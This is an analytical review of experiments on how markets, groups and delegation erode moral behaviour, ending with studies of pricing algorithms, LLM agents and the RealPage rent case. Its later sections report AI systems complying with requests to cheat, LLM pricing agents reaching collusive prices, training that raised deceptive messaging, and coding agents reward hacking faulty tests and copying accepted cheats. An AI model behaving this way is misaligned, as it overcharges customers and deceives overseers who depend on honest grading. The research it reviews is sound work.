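The best-known experiment, reported in *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), gave volunteers in Bonn a choice between money and the life of a mouse. The volunteers first watched a video of mice dying slowly in gas. The mice at stake were healthy, but a laboratory did not need them and would otherwise have killed them all, so the experiment saved many of them. The volunteers learned this only afterwards.

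In the simplest arrangement, 124 people each decided alone whether to let a mouse die for 10 euros or save it and get nothing. Forty-six per cent took the money. In another arrangement, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to divide 20 euros. If they agreed, each received a share and the mouse died, but either could save it by refusing to deal. They played ten rounds, and the researchers carried out the result of one, drawn at random. Of the 36 sellers, 72 per cent agreed at least once to let the mouse die for 10 euros or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76 per cent of sellers did so, according to Deckers, Falk and colleagues (2021), in *Homo Moralis*.

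Deckers and colleagues used the same data to study who was most willing to let the mouse die. Men were 13 percentage points more likely than women to do so, and people who scored well on a reasoning test were less affected by the market. But almost every kind of person was more likely to accept the mouse's death when trading.

Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Luetge and Rusch (2013) replied in a letter to *Science*, *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*, that this goes too far. They argued that the moral effects of a real market depend mostly on the rules around it, and that competition can even punish a seller who discriminates against some customers. They also pointed out that the experiment identifies no less harmful alternative to markets. Falk and Szech answered that they were studying harm to third parties and did not mean to question market economies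 as such. They suggested that traders see other people doing the same thing, share the guilt with a partner, and in a large market can tell themselves that somebody else would make the deal otherwise.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, object that Falk and Szech labelled their two conditions the wrong way round. A supermarket shopper looking at fair-trade chocolate faces a fixed price and chooses whether to pay the extra. The person who decides alone whether a mouse is worth 10 euros is in much the same position. Bargaining between two people over a sum known to both is rare in real markets and has more in common with wage negotiations. On this reading, the individual decision is the market condition, and moral values held up better in it than in the bargaining.

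Breyer and Weimann also prefer to count dead mice, and by that measure the arrangements hardly differ. When people decided alone, 45.9 per cent of the mice died, compared with 47.7 per cent when two people bargained. The second figure is far below the 72 per cent of sellers counted as willing because a seller needed to make only one cheap deal in ten rounds to be counted, whereas a mouse's fate depended on a single round.

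Falk and Szech answer that bargaining should have saved more mice than it did, because two people must agree before a mouse is killed. If 45.9 per cent of people would accept 10 euros, both members of a pair would do so only 21 per cent of the time. Breyer and Weimann reject this calculation, because someone who would settle for 4 euros can make a deal with someone who wants 15. The right benchmark must therefore be higher than 21 per cent, but they do not calculate how much higher. Bargaining may still have made people less scrupulous, with the need for two consents hiding the effect.

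Their last objection is that too many things changed at once. The bargainers had a partner, set their own price and played ten rounds, each with a one in ten chance of counting. Nobody can tell from the original data which of these differences mattered.

### One round or ten

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) designed an experiment with 666 people in Zurich to separate the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. The harm was the loss of a 60-Swiss-franc donation, enough to pay for surgery on a leprosy patient in India. In the market version, two people had three minutes to agree on how to divide 20 francs, and any agreement cancelled the donation. In the other version, one member of each pair decided alone, for every possible division of the 20 francs, whether to accept it or let the donation go ahead. Some people did the task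 once and others ten times.

A separate group of 62 people, included in the total, guessed how others would judge someone who took the money. All but one expected most people to call it inappropriate, so the choice had moral weight.

The table gives the share of people who were willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
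| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Falk and Szech compared one solitary choice with ten rounds of bargaining. In the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, the same comparison is between 41.2 and 74.5 per cent, close to the original gap. But people who bargained once were no less moral than people who decided alone once, and after ten rounds the difference between bargaining and deciding alone was too small to distinguish from chance. Bartling and colleagues conclude that repetition caused the gap.

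Part of the effect of repetition comes from how the researchers measured willingness. Like Falk and Szech, they classified each person by the lowest price that person accepted in any round, so someone who played ten rounds had ten chances to be counted as willing. When they used each person's median price instead, the ten-round figures fell to 57.1 per cent for solitary deciders and 56.6 per cent for bargainers, still well above the one-round figures.

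Of the 98 people who decided alone ten times, 41 never changed their price, and they were about as strict as the people who decided only once. At least once, 51 of the other 57 went down to 10 francs or less, but only 24 stayed at or below that price in every round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may have treated good behaviour in one round as a licence to behave worse in another. Average behaviour did not get worse from round to round, so repetition does not seem to have gradually weakened people's restraint.

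Bargaining can also conceal a person's lowest price. Someone who would have settled for 8 francs but was offered 12 looks stricter than they are. Bartling and colleagues therefore also counted everyone who would accept any amount up to 20 francs. This group made up 61.8 per cent of solitary deciders and 56.1 per cent of bargainers in one round, and 78.6 and 84.9 per cent over ten rounds. Neither difference was statistically significant.

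They stress that their results do not clear markets in general of blame. With about a hundred people in each group, they could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points. Repetition is also normal in real markets. A fisher faces the same temptation every morning, and the lake loses fish each time the fisher gives in, whether the market or the repetition is to blame.

### Forty-five tests of competition

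A single experiment may give an unusual result because of its design. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) therefore had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and randomly assigned 18,123 people to these experiments.

In one design, people solved puzzles and earned 10 pence for each correct answer they reported. In the competitive version, they earned another 70 pence if they reported more than a rival. The team measured cheating by comparing the reports with the real scores. In another design, 25 people did a dull task and the best performer won £10. Everyone then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity.

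On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.085 or 0.086 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 0.02 to 0.15. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. If behaviour follows a bell curve and one person is picked at random from each group, the person who did not compete will have behaved better about 52 times in 100. An ordinary experiment would need roughly 2,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of this size.

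The average is also somewhat fragile. It shrinks to about −0.065 without four designs in which dropout rates differed between the competitive and non-competitive versions. The half of the designs that other teams had rated most highly showed no clear effect.

Results varied between designs much more than chance would explain. In the teams' planned analyses, eight designs produced at least suggestive evidence that competition made behaviour worse, two produced evidence that it made behaviour better, and the rest were inconclusive. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Three features of the designs together explained at most 6.4 per cent of the variation: whether there was prize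 money, whether bad behaviour helped people win, and what kind of behaviour the team measured. So a single experiment, including the one with the mice, is weak evidence about competition in general.

Competition between firms could do a lot of harm even if its average effect on individuals is small. The one mill owner who filtered the waste went out of business, but nobody in these experiments went out of business for being honest. In terms of the Price equation, the experiments estimate how much competition changes the participants, and leave out the change that comes from some participants doing better than others. They would not detect an industry becoming much dirtier without any owner becoming less moral.

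### Groups in which one person is enough

A choice is pivotal if changing it would change the outcome. In Falk and Szech's market, each trader could save the mouse by refusing to deal. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, weakened that power by putting 128 people into groups of eight, each responsible for eight mice. Each person chose privately between 10 euros and nothing, and if even one member of a group took the money, all eight of its mice died.

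In these groups, 58.6 per cent of people took the money, compared with 46.0 per cent of those who decided alone about one mouse. All the groups' mice died, compared with 46 per cent of the mice in the individual decisions. Most of the difference in deaths follows from the rule that all eight members had to refuse the money to save their group's mice. Even if group members had behaved like people deciding alone, all eight would have refused in fewer than one group in a hundred, so their greater willingness to take the money added few deaths.

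Falk and colleagues explain the change in behaviour with a simple model. Someone who cares only about consequences takes the money if:

chance of being pivotal × value they put on the mice ≤ 10 euros

Suppose a woman would let the eight mice die only if she were paid at least 50 euros. Deciding alone, she refuses 10 euros. In a group, she should still refuse if she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that all the others will refuse, because 30 per cent of 50 euros is 15 euros, which is more than 10. If she thinks the chance is 10 per cent, the figure is only 5 euros, and she takes the money. Her decision makes it less likely that anyone else's refusal would save the mice, so people who care somewhat more about the mice may take the money too.

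As the model predicts, people who thought they were unlikely to be pivotal took the money more often. They might have convinced themselves that they were unlikely to be pivotal to justify taking it. To check, Falk and colleagues asked 87 people who took no part in a similar experiment to guess the probability of being pivotal in it, and their guesses were much the same as the participants'.

That similar experiment used a charity for children with cancer. People who decided alone could keep 10 euros or donate 15, and 39.7 per cent kept the money. In groups of eight, the whole joint donation of 120 euros was lost if even one person kept the money, and 58.3 per cent did. When the groups learned that the donation was lost and unexpectedly had to choose again, 70.8 per cent kept the money. Among people who decided alone, the share hardly changed the second time. Repetition had made a large difference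 to people who decided alone in Bartling and colleagues' experiment, but they knew from the start that they would play ten rounds.

The chance that all seven other members of a group would donate was about 0.2 per cent in the first round, so a person who gave up 10 euros added only about 26 cents to the expected donation. Almost everyone overestimated their chance of being pivotal, and this mistake made them behave better. Singer, Norcross and Kagan use expected effects to argue that a single purchase can matter, but the same reasoning favours taking the money here.

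In other groups, members chose one after another and could see what earlier members had done. About a third of the people who chose while the donation was still intact destroyed it. Once somebody had destroyed it, 95 per cent took the money. Only two of the 30 groups made a donation in the first round. The people who chose first were initially no more selfish than people who decided alone, but in the second round more than three quarters of them took the money.

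A minority refused the money even when they thought refusing would make no difference. In the simultaneous charity groups, three of the 17 people who put their chance of being pivotal at zero still gave up the money. Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14 per cent of the people in the mouse groups followed a moral rule whatever the consequences. They also estimate that people valued eight mice at 71 euros on average, and that only 9 per cent would have let all eight die for 10 euros if they had decided alone. These estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions. If they are roughly right, the groups destroyed something that most of their members valued far more than the money, as the mill owners do when they all dump their waste.

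In an earlier version of the study, Falk and Szech (2016) also let people choose the probability that a mouse would die and paid them in proportion to it. Someone who only weighed the money against the mouse's life would usually choose either the highest probability or zero. More than 30 per cent chose something in between, giving up some money but making it less certain that their choice would kill a mouse. Falk and Szech think these people wanted to make their responsibility less clear, though some may have been undecided.

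Whether they succeeded is a separate question. In every charity group that chose simultaneously, at least two people took the money, so no one could have saved the donation alone. Nobody was responsible for losing it under the strict definition in the formal models. Kutz would instead ask whether they had a joint project, which they did not. The experiment can't decide between such accounts, because it measures how many people act on an excuse, not whether the excuse is good. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief of Enron, who went to prison for his part in hiding the company's losses. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it."

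### When someone else would do it anyway

In his remark, Fastow both offers the replacement excuse and rejects it. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested whether people rely on this excuse when a competitor might take a profitable deal they turn down. In the 2017 version, they reported that people did not use the excuse if a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else could do so in their place. In the 2023 version, they say more cautiously that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the effect.

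On this account, the excuse influences people most when they have not yet settled whether an act is wrong. The first families on the lake to buy the better net may find it easy to say that their neighbours would buy one anyway, but they might find it harder if everyone already regarded the net as cheating.

A norm does not always have this effect. In an experimental market run by Ziegler and colleagues, people agreed that the selfish choice violated the norm but made it anyway, and moral behaviour collapsed completely. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, contrast this result with Bartling and Özdemir's. The kind of market may explain some of the difference. Ziegler and colleagues also studied markets in which one person can make several trades, and Deckers and colleagues report that moral erosion is stronger in such markets. If a few unscrupulous traders can take over every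 deal that others refuse, a norm prevents the harm only if nearly everybody follows it.

Danzer and Holzmann tested the excuse on more familiar purchases. Early in 2025 they surveyed 2,414 people in Germany, who chose between cheaper products and products with lower carbon dioxide emissions. One choice was between an 85-euro flight from Munich to Paris and a 110-euro train journey. Some people read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take the seat. Others read that the seat might stay empty, which suggests that refusing it would be a waste. In preliminary results, both excuses led to more selfish choices, and the excuse about waste had the larger effect. People who read the excuses also thought selfish choices were more common and more socially acceptable.

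The journey to Paris was hypothetical, but for a random fifth of the participants, Danzer and Holzmann carried out one choice by paying them the price difference or by funding an equivalent cut in emissions. Choosing the train could therefore prevent 156 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and no other traveller could undo this by taking the seat. The excuses changed people's choices even though they did not apply to these real consequences. However, some participants may have answered as if the journey were real, which would have made the excuses seem relevant.

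### Telling a machine what to do

People can also distance themselves from a harmful act by having a machine perform it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a test of honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60.

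Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report them and instructed it in one of three ways. They could state exactly what it should report for each number, choose a set of examples for it to learn from, or turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The results were almost the same in two studies with about 1,400 people in total.

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
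|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| Exact rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Examples for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| A general goal for the machine | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute most of this pattern to whether people had to admit to themselves that they were cheating. To cheat with exact rules, they had to write down that a two should become a six. With the dial, they only had to ask for profit and could leave the method to the machine. But honesty also fell when people gave exact rules, which the researchers had not expected, so vagueness cannot fully explain the pattern.

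The figure of 15 per cent needs some care because only one of the dial's seven settings, the one for the greatest accuracy, counted as honest. Someone who chose a setting at random would have counted as honest one time in seven, about as often as the participants did. However, Köbis and colleagues also compared the reported die rolls, and their main findings held. The second study let people choose whether to use the machine, and about half used it whichever kind of instruction was available.

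The only victim in the die-roll test is whoever pays the participants, so the test shows that people become less honest, but not that they would let a machine injure someone. There is also little doubt about who is responsible, because whoever turned the dial towards profit had been told what the machine was for and received the money. In a company, one person may set the goal, another build the system and a third collect the profit, which makes the dishonesty easier to hide.

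In another study, 390 people each wrote instructions in ordinary language, both for another person and for a language model. They were not significantly more likely to ask the model to cheat than to ask the person. But about half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when asked, although they were paid to follow instructions. Köbis and colleagues report that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

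Warnings made the models comply less often. An outright ban on misreporting die rolls worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity, and it worked best when the researchers added it to the end of each user's instructions. But writing such a ban requires knowing in advance how the cheating will be done, and a person who asks only for profit may not have thought about that.

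## Simulations and tests of competing algorithms

The language models in the die-roll study cheated because a person had told them to. Researchers have also tested what programs do when they compete or work together and nobody asks for anything harmful. People design these tests, but programs take every step once a test is running. If harm still appears, it can't be explained by anyone's greed or weak conscience during the test, though the people who set the programs' goals may still bear some responsibility.

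### Two programs that learn to set prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms that sell similar products. Each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price is about 1.47, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

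Each firm leaves its price to a program that uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and reward. The program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged in the last round, and a column for every price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each round, the program corrects the one cell it has just used:

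new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next row)

Here α is the weight of new experience, and δ is the value of next round's money compared with this round's. In the main experiment, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. If the old estimate was 5, the firm has just earned 0.3 and the best estimate in the next row is 5.2, the new estimate is about 5.04. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks a price at random instead, often at first and then more and more rarely.

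The programs started with no information about the market and could not communicate. Over 1,000 repetitions with two firms, their profits ended up on average 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The average was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. In early laboratory experiments, pairs of human sellers often kept prices high, but groups of three rarely did and groups of four almost never did. Calvano and colleagues add that groups of three or four people have matched the programs in some later experiments.

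Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high simply because the programs had never learned that a lower price would be more profitable. After both programs had settled on their prices, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, for example to about 1.54 if both had been charging 1.78. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. Economists call this pattern punishment, and it keeps prices high by making undercutting unprofitable. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut lowered that firm's future profits, typically by 3 or 4 per cent.

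Nobody wrote this punishment into the programs, but people did choose the two settings it depends on, which are memory of past prices and the weight given to future profits. Programs that could not remember past prices could not punish a price cut, and charged close to the competitive price. When δ was 0.35, which gives future profits little weight, the profit gain fell from 85 to 16 per cent.

A firm that installs such a program sets profit as the program's goal but may not know how the program will achieve it. In that case, the firm neither intends nor foresees the high price. But if a manager later looks at the prices and sees what is keeping them up, and the program is left running, the firm is allowing the result, like the lake council after it read the catch figures.

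### Criticism of the learning time and the algorithm

With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares such figures with a market in which prices change about once an hour. At that rate, 850,000 rounds would take 97 years. Learning is slow partly because a program cannot learn to cooperate with a rival that still prices at random, since such a rival does not punish price cuts. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion*, conclude that Q-learning finds collusive prices only on timescales irrelevant to a firm. They also object that the simulations commit all competitors to the same algorithm.

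Calvano and colleagues point out that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms could train their programs on a simulated market first. To test whether such training would carry over, they paired each trained program with one it had not trained with. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. If prices changed hourly, the recovery could still take years.

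*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing, and cites a result that Q-learning programs do not collude if they experiment enough. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) shows that high prices between programs without memory eventually disappear if experimentation continues, though they can last a long time. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which high prices become fixed once experimentation stops, and a minimum probability that this will happen. These results are compatible, because the outcome depends on how long the programs keep trying other prices, which a person chooses.

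Newer methods replace the table with a neural network, and their results vary. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that two of them are less prone to collusion than Q-learning. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that such methods always colluded in one model of a market and only sometimes in another. According to the latest version of *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Frick showed in 2026 that one modern method reaches high prices after much shorter training. Changing the program sometimes changes the result, so price competition between learning programs is not really agent-agnostic in Critch's sense.

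### Language models as price setters

A firm can use a language model to set prices without first training it in the firm's own market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested pairs of agents based on GPT-4 in the same simulated market. In each round, each agent read its instructions, the prices from the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The agents could not exchange messages and were not told that their competitor was a computer.

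Every agent had instructions to explore different strategies and to treat the user's long-run profit as its top priority. The rest of the wording came in two versions. The *profit prompt* repeated that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability. The *undercutting prompt* suggested including risky or aggressive options and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more of the product. Neither prompt suggested cooperating with a competitor or avoiding a price war.

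Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times, for 300 rounds. Over the last 50 rounds, agents with the undercutting prompt charged an average of 1.69, 15 per cent above the competitive price. Agents with the profit prompt charged substantially more, in some runs more than a monopolist would, and earned close to the monopoly profit. When the researchers asked agents with the profit prompt whether a lower price sells more, the answer was yes all 20 times, so missing information does not explain their higher prices.

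Fish and colleagues also told the agents in the undercutting prompt to prefer early profit to late profit, but the average price stayed at 1.69. This instruction should have lowered prices, because punishment only deters an agent that cares about later rounds. Concern about price wars even appeared more often in the agents' notes than before. A firm that wanted to prevent high prices by careful wording would have to test the wording, because common sense does not reliably predict its effect.

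To test whether the notes influenced prices, the researchers went back to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran it. The next price was 0.039 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes did influence prices, but these effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Fear of price wars is probably only part of the explanation.

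In some runs, one agent had the profit prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less than its rival and earned more. The experiment did not include copying, but if firms copied whichever competitor earned more, the undercutting prompt would spread and customers would gain. Selection might then protect the public, unlike on the river with the ten mills.

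Fish and colleagues found similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2, when they repeated the profit-prompt experiment in February 2026. The average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to supply and divided the market between them. In 2026 Anthropic ran experiments on groups of its own agents. *When AI Agents Clash*, on the trade site Techstrong.ai, reports that after the agents lost their private channel, they used public listings to match prices "to the penny". Matching prices does not by itself show that customers lost anything, since competition also pushes the prices of identical goods together. Anthropic expects that some future institutions will consist only of agents, wherever agents outcompete people on speed or cost.

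*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls collusion of this kind autonomous because no human designed it. But a human set the goal of long-run profit, and the merchant who sets that goal also gets the money. Fish and colleagues imagine a merchant who asks the model whether it would collude. When they put the question to GPT-4, the answer was no. Many merchants could therefore act in good faith and still overcharge their customers together. Such merchants had a good excuse before these experiments, but as the results spread, it becomes harder for them to deny that they should have known. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, as saying "'The model did it' is not compliance" in May 2026.

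The merchants also have more control than the families on the lake. Either firm in a pair can override its agent and charge 1.47, which would benefit its own customers at once. The rival's agent would probably cut its price too, because that is how it responds to undercutting. The harm continues only as long as neither firm is willing to give up the extra profit.

### Training for sales, votes and attention

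Competition can also affect what companies train their models to say. In *Moloch's Bargain*, named after Scott Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom chose one of the two messages. Training then made the writing model more likely to produce messages like the winner.

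El and Zou measured success by comparing messages from the trained and untrained models head to head, so a win rate of 50 per cent would mean training had made no difference. They used GPT-4o to check messages for false or harmful content. The table shows results for models that were also trained to predict the audience's reasons.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Type of content | Before | After |
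|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

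The best evidence for El and Zou's conclusion is that disinformation nearly tripled in the Qwen model's social media posts. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. But the Llama model's posts became both more accurate and more popular, so gaining an audience does not always require deception.

El and Zou's abstract makes their results sound more dramatic than their table does. It reports that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The "sales" are extra wins with a simulated audience, and the two figures come from different training runs. The run that gained 6.3 points raised deception by only 5.7 per cent. In the run with the 14.0 per cent rise, shown in the table's first row, the number of misleading pitches went from about 23 to about 27 out of 1,024. When El and Zou repeated the check on the untrained model, its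 rate of misleading pitches varied between 1.76 and 2.54 per cent, so a rise of about four pitches could easily be noise.

El and Zou also tried an audience described by age, sex, education, place and income instead of by biography. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again rose by nearly a fifth on average. Disinformation in the election messages did not change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Whether populist rhetoric belongs on a list of harms is also debatable. They grant that it can reflect genuine public feeling, but count it because it often oversimplifies issues and divides people.

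The simulated audience's preferences carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou tested. Shown pairs of sales pitches, people preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. This shows that the pitches became more persuasive, but it doesn't show that deception was the reason. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers may know things a simulated audience does not, and can penalise a false claim. A buyer who finds that the "silicone" case for a watch is made of something else can return it and leave a bad review.

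El and Zou explicitly instructed the models to be truthful. Most messages passed the check, so the instructions or the models' earlier training worked in most cases, but they did not prevent the increases in deception. El and Zou rewarded only approval, so training reinforced whatever won it. Nobody chose deception, but a company that trained a model this way would have chosen a measure that counts an undetected falsehood as a success, and it could hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable.

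The study also contains less competition than its title suggests. Both messages in each training pair came from the same model, and a monopolist that wanted to please its customers could train a model in the same way. The experiment tests what happens when somebody optimises for approval, but it leaves out the other half of Alexander's story, in which rivals force companies to do so. When El and Zou tried to train another model through OpenAI's service, the service blocked the election material, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media. A supplier can therefore prevent a whole category of such training for all its customers, which no single seller or candidate could do.

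### Cheating that spreads among agents

Firms in Alchian's market both compete with and imitate each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested imitation among AI agents in 17 preregistered experiments. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

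The agents wrote code for problems in which one of the tests was wrong. For example, a test of an addition program might pass only if the program returns five for two plus two, so every correct solution fails it. An agent can cheat by writing code that adds properly but returns five in that one case. The agents had instructions not to do this, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

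Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which did not permit cheating but said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 agents did.

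Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying of it from 96 to 68 per cent.

Vaid also added an AI supervisor to review each submission. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat produced one themselves. The supervisor would presumably have rejected most of these too. Checking outputs one at a time can keep bad code from reaching customers without stopping agents from writing it, especially if other agents can still read the rejected work.

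The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbours' unlabelled submissions from the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. When the honest agents said nothing, the share of cheaters grew from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without. The gap may exaggerate the influence of neighbours, because Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours once cheating had started to spread. The experiments that controlled exactly what each agent saw are better evidence of cause.

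Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating. When they posted warnings that the test was faulty, only 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a smaller experiment, 20 per cent of warned agents cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, but 82 per cent did if the system had already accepted it. Nearly everyone in Falk and colleagues' charity groups also gave in once somebody else had destroyed the donation, but they could no longer save anything by refusing, whereas Vaid's agents could still have reported the faulty test.

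The habit did not always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not seen one). But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule.

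Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Other models copied less, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The same cheat in the same record therefore spreads or dies out depending on which model reads it, so this process is not agent-agnostic either. However, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so one company's models can't be assumed to be immune.

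Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often one would appear in ordinary work. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind test in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems and shared their successful solutions. One agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the grading system, and the trick spread through the shared library. DeepMind reports that, without outside intervention, some agents that were reluctant at first adopted the trick "in response to competitive pressure", while others objected.

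No agent in Vaid's teams had the goal of cheating, and the written rules prohibited it. Human intention therefore played a smaller part in these results than in high prices, which at least serve the profit that a merchant asked for. But a person wrote the sentence about acceptance and set up an automatic check that contradicted the rules, and in a company it would be somebody's job to notice the contradiction. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has also passed tests that the agents cannot see. A manager who knows this and leaves the check unchanged can no longer say that the agents learned to cheat by themselves.

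## Records of markets and algorithms in use

### Petrol stations in Germany

Software that sets petrol prices automatically became widely available in Germany in 2017. German stations must report their price changes to a public authority, and many have only one or two competitors nearby, so economists can compare what happened in many small markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for stations with and without competitors.

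The researchers first had to work out which stations had the software, because nobody had published a list. They looked for stations whose behaviour had changed suddenly and permanently, for example by changing prices more often or responding faster to a rival. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widely available, which suggests that the test was detecting its adoption.

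Comparing these stations with the rest could still mislead. A manager might buy the software because a new housing estate is about to bring more customers, in which case the station would have earned more anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on decisions by the brands' headquarters. A chain seldom adopts software nationwide because of conditions on one street, so adoption that follows from its decision is largely unrelated to local conditions. Economists call such a decision an instrument, and it works only if it affects local profits solely through adoption of the software. A chain that also renegotiated its fuel supply in the same month could fail this condition.

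In the 2020 version of the study, Assad and the same co-authors reported that adopting the software raised margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it, and rose by 28 per cent if both did. On an invented margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent rise would add about €1.12 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

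If the software were simply better at predicting demand, it should also have helped stations without competitors. It apparently didn't, so the more likely explanation is that the programs weakened competition. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit programs that need time to learn. But a year is far less than the 97 years that critics calculated for the simulated programs, so the real ones either learned faster or raised prices in some other way.

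Price records cannot show what the managers wanted. They presumably bought the software to earn more, but the economists knew of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software firm had behaved anticompetitively. The results for two-station markets suggest that either manager could have kept prices down by not adopting the software. It is less clear that a manager could have lowered prices later by giving it up, because the study compares markets at different stages of adoption and does not follow stations that stopped using the software.

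### Landlords who share a program

Rival firms can also buy their software from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the concern that the supplier could then coordinate prices among its customers. American renters and prosecutors have accused the Texas company RealPage of doing this with rents. The government alleged, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026), that RealPage collected private information from landlords and ran it through its software to align their prices.

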